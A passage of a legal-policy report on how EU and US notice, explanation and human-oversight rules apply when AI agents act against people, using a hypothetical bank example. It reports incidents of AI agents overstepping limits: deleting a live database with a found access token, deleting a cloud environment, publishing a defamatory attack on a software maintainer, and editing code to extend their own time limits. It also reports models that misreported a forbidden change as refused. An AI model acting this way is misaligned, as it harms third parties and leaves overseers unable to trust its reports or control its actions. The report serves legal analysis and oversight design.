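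Articles 14 and 22 differ less in practice than in wording, because data protection authorities and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal already look for real human influence under Article 22. But an employer can still pass either test while failing the other. If the agent holds each rejection for two hours so that a capable supervisor can stop any that look wrong, this may well satisfy Article 14. Yet the rejections she never looks at are still solely automated, so the employer needs an exception under Article 22. If a recruiter instead makes a genuine decision on every application, Article 22 no longer applies, but Article 14 still requires that someone be able to notice, for instance, that the agent's summaries keep leaving out foreign degrees.

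Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve an agent's actions and oversee the agent, but they warn of a conflict, because that person would be judging a process they help to run. Where a separate overseer isn't feasible, they suggest that someone at another level review patterns across many decisions. Approval before high-impact actions can therefore protect the individual applicant, but it only partly answers the critics, because somebody also has to check whether the approver is still paying attention.

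Baum and Laux think people may still control agents that are too fast to supervise step by step, by setting limits in advance and revising those limits as they learn how the system behaves. They compare this to a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for the driver to correct but has settings that a person can adjust. In the bank example, a rule barring the agent from cancelling any transfer above a certain amount would have helped the customer more than an employee with a stop button. Such a limit probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the Article also requires that people can monitor and interrupt the system while it runs.

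### When the rules start, and the missing standard

In the adopted text of the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products. They did not change the wording of Article 14. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

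The rules also exempt systems already on the market or in service when they start to apply, unless a system's design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 as long as the agent's design didn't change significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. Drift is a harder case because the agent's behaviour changes without anyone redesigning it, so the agents that are hardest to oversee might stay exempt the longest.

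The legislators said they agreed to the delay partly because technical standards were late. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

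The oversight standard appears to be some way behind the logging standard. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described a single draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft that went out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Transparency and human oversight now have a separate draft, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), which Serbia's standards institute (ISS) registered as a new project in March. Its stated scope includes requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, but doesn't mention agents.

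Providers can get some help from the *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. But a company designing a recruitment agent today has no harmonised standard that defines a safe state or specifies which of the agent's actions should wait for a person.

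## How do US notice and appeal rules apply when an agent acts?

The United States has no general equivalent of the European rules. Whether a person hears about an automated action depends on what the action concerned and where she lives. Two federal statutes from the 1970s cover credit and consumer reports, and newer California and Colorado rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

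### What a lender must explain, and by when

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify a consumer when it takes adverse action against her. Adverse action includes refusing her credit on roughly the terms she requested. It also includes closing her account or changing its terms to her disadvantage, unless the lender does the same to substantially all accounts of that class. Regulation B therefore covers actions on existing accounts as well as refusals of credit, whether they come from a clerk, a scoring program or an agent.

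Regulation B covers only credit, however. The text reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002* defines an account as "an extension of credit", which includes a credit card but not a current account. The definition of adverse action also excludes some steps lenders take against existing borrowers, such as those taken because an account is inactive or in default. It generally excludes declining a single card payment in a shop too. An agent could decline a customer's card in ten shops in one afternoon without the bank owing her a notice, unless the refusals amounted to a change in the terms of her account.

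The lender has 30 days to send the notice. For an application, the period starts once the lender has all the information it normally considers, according to the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B. For an existing account, it starts when the lender acts. The lender may state its reasons in the notice or, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained, only tell the consumer that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to reply. A consumer who asks on the day she gets the notice may therefore wait 60 days from the action to learn the reasons for it.

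The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply say that an applicant missed its qualifying score or failed its internal standards. Under the Bureau's interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This requires less than the European right to an explanation. But the lender still has to know which factors mattered, and an agent's own account of them may be false.

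Agents that talk to customers create a further problem, because a lender can refuse credit even if no one has filled in a form. The CFPB gives the example of a lender that tells a consumer it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on her record. The lender has evaluated her information, decided against her and told her so, so the exchange counts as a refused application and the lender owes her a notice. If a bank's agent says the same thing in a chat, the bank owes her a notice too. It will miss the deadline unless its software detects that the conversation included a refusal.

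### The Bureau's withdrawn guidance

In 2022 and 2023 the Bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. When it announced the first, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Under that circular, a lender may not use such an algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give accurate reasons. For an agent, this would be a condition on deployment, so a bank shouldn't let its agent cut credit limits if the bank couldn't find out why the agent did so.

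The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. The Bureau said that a lender can't rely on the checklist if none of the listed reasons accurately describes why it made its decision. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent her money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

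Neither circular is in force. The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 opinion that ECOA protects existing borrowers as well as applicants (Federal Register, 2025). It said it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies. It also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that the Bureau has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

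The withdrawal probably affects enforcement more than the law. The circulars interpreted a duty that is in the statute and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complex models. The NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court. The argument about existing borrowers is easier to challenge, because a few courts had held that ECOA protects only people currently seeking credit. Regulation B suggests otherwise, because its sample notices cover adverse action "on an application or account" (CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, last checked in August 2026).

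The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns notices. The most important for agents removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) strongly criticises the rule, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the statute.

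An effects test suits agents because no one has to prove what a language model intended. Without that test, a customer who suspects discrimination depends more on the reasons in her notice.

### Notice after the action and notice before it

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates consumer reports, the files that credit bureaus and background-check companies sell about people. Section 615(a) requires anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on such a report to notify the consumer. The notice must name the company that supplied the report and state that the consumer can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the decision used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the score and the key factors behind it. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that lenders must give their reasons in ECOA notices,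 partly to protect people against discrimination, while FCRA notices alert people that negative information was the basis for the action.

The FCRA covers more kinds of action than ECOA. Its definition of adverse action includes decisions about insurance and employment, as well as actions against a consumer's interests in connection with a transaction she started or a review of her account. A frozen current account could therefore qualify. But the duty to give notice under section 615(a) depends on where the information came from, and it doesn't apply if an agent acts only on the bank's own records.

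The Supreme Court held in Safeco Insurance v. Burr (2007) that an action is "based on" a consumer report only if the report was a necessary condition for it. This is hard to check when an agent acts. The agent may read the report along with a year of payments and several emails, and its log and repeated test runs may not show whether the report was necessary. Safeco also doesn't address a report that made an account freeze much more likely but wasn't strictly necessary. A cautious bank would send the notice whenever its agent had read a report, which costs little.

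For employment, the FCRA adds duties before the employer acts. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain a report about her. If it then intends to reject her because of the report, section 604(b)(3) requires it to first give her a copy and a written description of her rights. The statute doesn't say how long the employer must then wait, but many employers allow about five business days. If the employer does reject her, it must also send the ordinary notice afterwards.

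US law thus already has both models. A rejected borrower learns of a false entry in her file after the refusal, while a job applicant sees it when she can still change the outcome. This difference is plausibly justified because the lender can still make the loan next month, but the employer may have hired someone else by then. Like the job, the house in the bank example could go to someone else in the meantime.

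The employment rule doesn't require a human to make the decision. An agent could comply by sending the report, waiting five days and reading any reply before it sent the rejection. This is much cheaper than having an employee approve each rejection first, and the applicant knows things about herself that an employee wouldn't. It works less well if she overlooks the message or doesn't understand the report. The agent might also give her reply too little weight, and section 604(b)(3) doesn't require the employer to answer her.

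Congress made an exception for some transport jobs. If a trucking company has dealt with an applicant only by post, telephone or computer, it may reject her without advance notice and notify her within three business days. Most people who apply through a recruitment agent also deal with the employer only by computer, so extending the exception to other jobs would largely end advance notice.

Recruitment agents can also fall outside the rule because of how they get their information. An employer that buys a background report must show it to the applicant, but one whose agent searches the web for her name may not have obtained a consumer report. Applicants are therefore less likely to see the results in advance when the employer's own agent does more of the research. An outside supplier that gathers the information and sells it to employers may be a consumer reporting agency. The Bureau addressed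 scores and dossiers for hiring in a 2024 circular, which it withdrew with the others.

### California's opt-out and appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision". Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of responses to public comments, the agency confirmed that the covered technology includes technology that uses AI.

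A significant decision results in the provision or denial of financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The definitions include many actions that an agent could take itself. Financial services include transmitting funds and providing current accounts, and decisions about work include suspending or dismissing an independent contractor. A rule about "denial" applies easily to a blocked payment, but less easily when someone keeps a service on worse terms.

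A business that makes such decisions has duties at several stages:

- *Before it starts using the technology*, it must assess the risks to consumers' privacy. It must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, such as one that creates new negative impacts. Businesses already using the technology when the regulations took effect have until the end of 2027 to do their first assessment.
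- *Before it processes a person's data for the decision*, it must give her a notice that explains the specific purpose, how the technology works and what rights she has.
- *At any time*, it must let her opt out, unless an exception applies. If she opts out before processing begins, the business may not start. If she does so later, it has up to 15 business days to stop.
- *If she asks after a decision*, it must explain the logic of the technology, the output about her and how it used that output.

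A business can give one early notice for systematic use of the same technology, without warning customers about any particular action. A customer might read the notice when she opens her account and hear nothing more until an agent blocks a payment three years later. Material changes are another weak point because a business can't update its assessment for drift it hasn't noticed.

California's opt-out is stronger, because it lets a person refuse automated decisions in advance. But a business doesn't have to offer it if the person can appeal to a human who must consider what they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision. There is no separate exception for fraud prevention. A bank that offered only the opt-out would let fraudsters opt out of its fraud checks, so it would almost certainly offer the appeal instead. The bank generally has 45 days to respond to an appeal and can extend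 this to 90, and the regulations don't suspend the decision in the meantime. California's rule therefore leaves people with review after the fact in the cases where an agent is most likely to act fast.

Employers are exempt from offering an opt-out or an appeal for hiring decisions if they use the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, it works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A scoring program can meet the first condition more easily than an agent that also negotiates salaries or predicts who might leave within a year.

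The explanation rule also works poorly for agents. If a business has used the technology on someone more than four times in twelve months, it may summarise the outputs and describe the factors that mattered on average. A lender that scores a borrower every month can save some paperwork this way. But an agent can exceed four uses within minutes, and the person affected would learn little about the decision that hurt them from an average over hundreds of small ones. A better rule would keep the summary for routine decisions and require an individual explanation for any decision the person asks about.

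In *The ADM moment*, Min argues that privacy law can cover agents better than AI-specific statutes, because those statutes regulate systems when they enter the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. California's regulations only partly support this argument. They apply wherever a decision happens, without a list of high-risk systems, but their main advance duties apply once, before use begins.

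### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law removes many of the earlier procedural duties, including impact assessments. Colorado has therefore moved in the opposite direction from California on checks before deployment.

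The remaining provisions concern individual decisions. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) describes a duty to notify people before a consequential decision and to explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026) also describes rights to correction and meaningful human review, and a duty to keep records for three years. That period is six times the EU AI Act's minimum for logs and much closer to the length of a real dispute.

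Colorado's law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). This test differs from California's and from Article 22 of the GDPR. In California, a bank can avoid the rules by having a capable employee make a genuine decision on each case. In Colorado, the bank would still owe the customer a notice and an explanation if the agent's proposal had materially influenced the employee's decision. Companies therefore have no reason to add a token reviewer to escape the Colorado law.

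Colorado's law seems written more for refusals than for actions. According to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, it covers people whose "access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado" a decision evaluates. That describes job and loan applicants well. It may also describe someone who loses access to a service she already had, but a company could argue that its agent was enforcing a contract and not evaluating anyone.

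Some details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general must finish before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI, the developer of the Grok models, could delay that date.

### Who gives notice when several firms are involved?

Under ECOA, the lender must send the notice even if another company supplied the model or made the decision, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. A bank may pay its agent's developer to send the notices, but the bank remains liable if they are late or wrong.

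Regulation B also has a rule for intermediaries that apply to several lenders for the same person, which would fit a consumer's personal agent. Suppose the agent applies to twenty lenders, nineteen refuse, and the consumer accepts the twentieth's offer. The nineteen don't have to notify her. If she accepts no offer, each lender that refused must send a notice, directly or through the intermediary. The rule spares people unnecessary letters when a broker finds them a loan. But when an agent can apply to many lenders at once, the rule could also keep a consumer from learning that most of them refused her because of the same error.

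Under section 615(a) of the FCRA, whoever takes the adverse action must give the notice. If one company's agent flags a person and another company's agent refuses her, the second company owes the notice, provided the flag came in a consumer report. She learns who supplied the flag and can dispute it with that supplier. This avoids the gap that worried the European judges in SCHUFA, where the lender couldn't explain a score someone else had produced. The notice must include any credit score and its key factors, but it needn't describe anything else in the report, so she still has to request a copy and work out how it affected the decision.

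California puts its duties on the business that uses the technology to make the decision. Service providers must help that business answer requests for an explanation. When someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must tell the other companies that process their data with the same technology to stop. This rule makes sense for agents that hand tasks to one another, but it covers only the companies the business knows about.

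None of these laws requires any single company to describe the whole chain of events. If agents at four companies each took one step, a person could receive four correct notices and still not know which step started the rest.

### The notices for the bank's four actions

The table below shows how the rules would apply to the four actions if the bank and its customer were in California. The last column assumes that the state's rules cover the bank, which is doubtful.

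| Action | ECOA | FCRA | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the credit limit | Notice within 30 days | Notice if a consumer report was a necessary cause | Arguable, because she keeps some credit |
| Freezing the current account | None | Notice if a consumer report was a necessary cause | Probably covered |
| Cancelling the transfer | None | Notice if a consumer report was a necessary cause | Covered |
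| Reporting her to the fraud register | None | Probably none from the bank | Probably not covered |

Only the decision about her credit limit certainly triggers a federal notice, and that decision harmed her least. The notice may arrive a month after she lost the house, and it could cover only the credit card. The bank would have to give a specific reason, such as a fraud alert, but it wouldn't have to explain how the alert counted against her. She might therefore not discover that the alert concerned someone else with a similar name.

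She would be better off if the alert had come from a consumer reporting company. The bank would then have to name that company, and she could get her file and see the mistake. The FCRA sets no fixed deadline for this notice. In 2021 the Bureau said that a reporting company shouldn't match records to people by name alone, but it withdrew that opinion in 2025. If the alert came from the bank's own systems, the FCRA doesn't require the bank to notify her of the freeze or the cancelled transfer. She would soon notice both, but she wouldn't learn why they happened or how to contest them.

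California's regulations would help her more, since they specifically mention transmitting funds. She could demand an explanation and probably appeal to a human. But the statute behind the regulations exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. A bank's records of a customer's payments are a typical example of such information. *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026) reproduces the statute's wording, which also exempts some data covered by the FCRA.

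Capco's *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules* argues that banks can't rely on this exemption because the regulations explicitly cover financial decisions. The argument is weak, since a state agency can't remove a statutory exemption. The references to financial services still have some effect when a decision rests on data the federal law doesn't cover, and Capco is right that agents often mix data from several sources. But the agent in the bank example relied mainly on data from the customer's own account, so she probably has no rights under the California rules.

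Colorado's 30-day explanation would fit the credit limit best, and perhaps the freeze and the cancelled transfer, if the new law covers those decisions. Her right to human review could get the account reopened, but it would come too late for the house.

The report to the fraud register is the action she is least likely to hear about. The FCRA requires a bank to tell a customer when it reports negative credit information about her, such as late payments or defaults, to a nationwide credit bureau, but this rule doesn't cover suspected fraud. If the agent had also reported her suspicious transactions to the government, federal law would forbid the bank from telling her. If banks use the register to decide whom to accept, it probably counts as a consumer reporting company, in which case she can dispute the entry and the register must normally investigate within 30 days. But she first has to know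 that the entry exists, and nobody has to tell her until another lender refuses her because of it.

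## What can review still do when an action cannot be undone?

Rights to notice, explanation and appeal mostly take effect after an agent has acted, so their value depends on what somebody can still correct. Some agent actions can be freely reversed, some can be reversed only with some loss or for a limited time, and some cannot be reversed at all.

### Three kinds of action

An agent that moves a meeting can move it back, without inconveniencing anyone if nobody has read the invitation yet. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the company may recover the money, but it has to ask the customer, who may have spent it. An agent that emails one patient's test results to another can't make the recipient forget them.

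Computer scientists make similar distinctions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an agent's action reversible if a second action returns the world exactly to its earlier state. An action is "compensable" if it has no exact inverse but a further step leaves things in an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such step exists or it costs too much. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky tool calls, turns similar categories into a score. An exact inverse scores *w* and a compensating action scores *w* × (1 − loss), so a remedy that loses a fifth of the value scores 0.8*w*. An action that can be reversed only within a limit, such as a return period, scores *w* while the limit holds and zero afterwards, so the same action can become irreversible over time.

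In *Revisable by Design*, an "acceptable" result is one that is acceptable under the task's new specification, which may not make it acceptable to the person affected. A bank that reissues a cancelled transfer the next day might meet that standard even though its customer has lost the house.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets stricter conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, and whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the bank example, the lower credit limit meets these conditions if the customer hasn't tried to use the card. The report to the fraud register doesn't, because another organisation has already received it. The frozen account stops meeting them once a payment bounces, and the cancelled transfer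 stops meeting them once the seller accepts another buyer.

The kind of action therefore depends on the person affected as well as on the software:

| Action | What the software can do later | What the person may already have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a job application | Reopen it | The job, if the employer has hired someone else |
| Freezing an account | Unfreeze it | A rent payment that bounced |
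| Deleting a customer's records | Restore them while a backup exists | A booking or a deadline |
| Cancelling a payment | Send a new one | Whatever the payment was meant to secure |
| Publishing an accusation | Delete the page | Her reputation with people who read it |

A company can't know what every payment means to every customer, so it will have to classify actions by type and assume the worst where it is unsure. Waghmare and Sufi's system does something like this by putting any tool call it doesn't recognise in the least reversible of five classes.

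An action can also remain wrong after someone has reversed its effects. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) distinguishes damage that the software can't undo, such as a deletion, from cases where nobody can undo the act itself. If an agent makes a change that a committee should have approved first, resetting the database doesn't supply the missing approval. The same applies where the law requires a human to decide, as with Uber's automatic suspensions.

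### Three incidents

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to a Financial Times story summarised by Reuters, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error in misconfiguring access controls and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. GeekWire places that region in mainland China. The outage was therefore much smaller than the "regional outage" that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe.

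The two accounts are partly compatible. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The permissions explain why the deletion went through, but not why the agent chose it. The service came back, and Amazon mentioned no lost data in its statement. No automated-decision right would have applied, because the agent's decision concerned a computing environment, not a person. A customer who suffered a loss would have had to rely on its contract with Amazon.

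A deletion in April 2026 did more harm to people who had nothing to do with the agent. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running the language model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds. This also erased the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. When renters arrived for their cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

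The hosting company, Railway, had separate disaster backups and recovered the data that weekend. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the restoration took half an hour once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that customers who delete a volume through the company's dashboard can undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent's command had used an older route that lacked this delay. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway has since extended the delay to that route.

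The renters would have had no rights under automated-decision law either, because the agent hadn't decided anything about them. If the GDPR had applied, the loss of their bookings could have been a personal data breach. A breach brings duties to secure data and sometimes to notify people, but no right to have a decision reconsidered.

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the agent software OpenClaw, published an 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. He had closed a request from the agent because the project requires a human who understands the changes to take part in any new contribution, a rule he explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published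 a Hit Piece on Me*, says the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity by the agent.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces on The Shamblog, denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the complaints, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He has no logs of what the operator told the agent.

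The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh's prompt public reply seems to have protected his reputation so far. PC Gamer quotes his worry that an AI screening a future job application might find the attack and report that he is a "prejudiced hypocrite".

Article 22 would fit Shambaugh's case poorly, even if EU law applied. The agent judged him and its post could harm him, but publishing an accusation isn't obviously a decision about him in the Article's sense. US adverse-action rules don't cover it either, since the agent refused him neither credit nor a job. Other laws fit better. The CJEU has held that publishing personal data on the open internet isn't exempt as a household activity, so the operator could be a controller and might have to erase the post. Shambaugh might also sue for defamation. But he would need to know who the operator is. If an employer's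 agent read the post and rejected him, he could more easily use automated-decision law, because an identifiable company would have made a decision about him, though he would first have to find out that this had happened.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

The most direct usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public developer interface and had its own model, Claude, classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a human when none was involved, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

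The sample is also limited to one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Long tasks count for more because each repeated edit to a file is a separate call. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, which may have made the 0.8% figure too high or too low.

The study's main weakness for automated-decision law is that it looked at tool calls in isolation. Claude had the instructions and conversation behind each call, but no information about what happened to people afterwards, so it might well have classified the cancelled transfer as reversible. The share of actions that are irreversible *for someone* could therefore be higher than 0.8%.

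Even a small share becomes a large number at high volume. Suppose a bank's agents make a million tool calls a day and Anthropic's percentage applies to them:

- 1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000 irreversible actions a day, or 2.92 million a year.
- If one in a thousand of these is a mistake, the bank makes eight irreversible mistakes a day, or 2,920 a year.

If irreversible calls lacked human involvement as often as other calls, no human would be involved in about 2,160 of the 8,000 made each day. Companies may guard such calls more closely, which would lower the number.

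The chance of at least one irreversible action also grows over a long task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance for a task with 100 calls would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. In reality, irreversible calls will cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that answers customers' emails makes one with every reply, while an agent that tidies up code may never make one.

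Counting the tools available to agents gives a very different result. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools and put 115 of them, or 21.5%, in the least reversible class. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because an agent may rarely use a tool it has access to. The labels are also drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the catalogue's rating for 75 and rated 67 as less reversible. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might see an action's effects and who could reverse them. A legal rule that depended on reversibility would have to settle those questions.

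The number of consequential actions has probably grown since Anthropic took its sample. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools, using downloads to approximate use. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. In a later study of its coding agent, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

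### What later review still achieves

Records are usually the easiest thing to repair. Under the GDPR, the bank must correct inaccurate data about its customer. It must also tell the organisations that received the data, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If no lender has acted on the fraud-register entry yet, a correction may give her nearly everything she needs.

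Correction can work even for a publication if its publisher is accountable. While covering the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica attributed quotes to him that an AI tool had invented. It retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as an example of the system working. He had no editor to complain to about the agent's attack.

Reviewers need to check the records an agent affected, not just the agent's report. Khurdi found that models from one family made a forbidden change in a database while stating that they had refused to make it. Someone who read only the transcript would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

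Later review can also prevent the same harm from happening to others. If a fraud alert about someone with a similar name misled the bank's agent about one customer, it may have misled the agent about others, and one complaint could lead the bank to find them. Companies do change their systems after failures. Railway added the missing delay, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

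It's harder to show that a fix has worked. Khurdi put nine models through 2,128 runs in simulated business systems and found no task on which a model caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. At that failure rate, a company would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Newer models may fail less often, but the company would then need more runs, 299 if the fault occurred in 1% of them. If a bank repeats the customer's case once without a problem, that is therefore very weak evidence that its fix worked.

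An investigation can also establish who was responsible, even if the companies involved disagree. In the PocketOS case, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with an access token that permitted everything. The records show that PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could find it and that Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. These facts are a more reliable basis for dividing responsibility than the "confession" the agent wrote afterwards, listing the safety rules it had broken.

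These findings can support a claim for damages. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible. The bank's customer could claim her wasted legal fees, perhaps the extra cost of a comparable house, and her distress. She would have to prove that the bank broke the GDPR and that the breach caused her loss.

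Causation may be the hardest part of the customer's claim. If the breach was the lack of a human decision, the bank could argue that an employee would have cancelled the transfer too. Repeated test runs could show how the false alert affected the agent, but not what an employee would have done. The customer could reply that a competent employee would have phoned her and cleared up the mistake. Her argument seems stronger because the payment was so large, though a court might want evidence of how the bank's staff handled similar cases.

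She might also consider a claim against the agent's supplier. Nannini and colleagues list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that may apply to agents. It covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it allows claims for the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. It could help someone whose agent deleted her family photographs, but probably not someone who lost a house purchase, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

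### Where review comes too late

Damages can pay for another house, but they can't reverse the sale, make readers forget an accusation, or give a job applicant the year she would have spent in the job. Some losses are individually too small to justify a court case, even if an agent causes thousands of them. Nobody can claim for a harm they never discover, or collect from an operator they can't identify.

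Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time, and a company can meet its legal deadline for responding after that time has passed. Railway's customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion. The GDPR generally gives a controller a month to respond to a person's request, and the American deadlines for credit notices and appeals are about as long or longer. An immediate text message with a way to reach someone who could restore the data or release the money would protect people better than a thorough explanation a month later. If the action could never be reversed, the message would have to come before it.

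## Does human approval before the action work better?

If the bank's agent had needed an employee's approval to cancel the transfer, the employee could have stopped the cancellation while the house was still for sale. Prior approval is therefore the obvious remedy for irreversible actions, but it works only if the approver notices mistakes. So far, people seem to do this badly when they face many small requests. They may do better with a few larger ones, though there is little evidence for this.

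### Ways to arrange approval

An employee can approve every tool call an agent makes, which was the default for most subscribers to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, until August 2026. She can approve the agent's plan once, before it starts. She can approve only the calls on a list of risky ones, such as freezing an account or cancelling a large payment. Or she can let the agent run without asking for approval and watch, ready to interrupt it.

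A person who approves each of an agent's actions has the most control in theory, but she sees each step separately and may miss a harmful combination. If she approves a plan instead, she sees the steps together, but before the agent has met any obstacles. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a user asks for, what an agent plans and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They cite the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had set time limits for experiments, and when an experiment ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Approval of a plan to run the experiment within the limit would not have covered that change.

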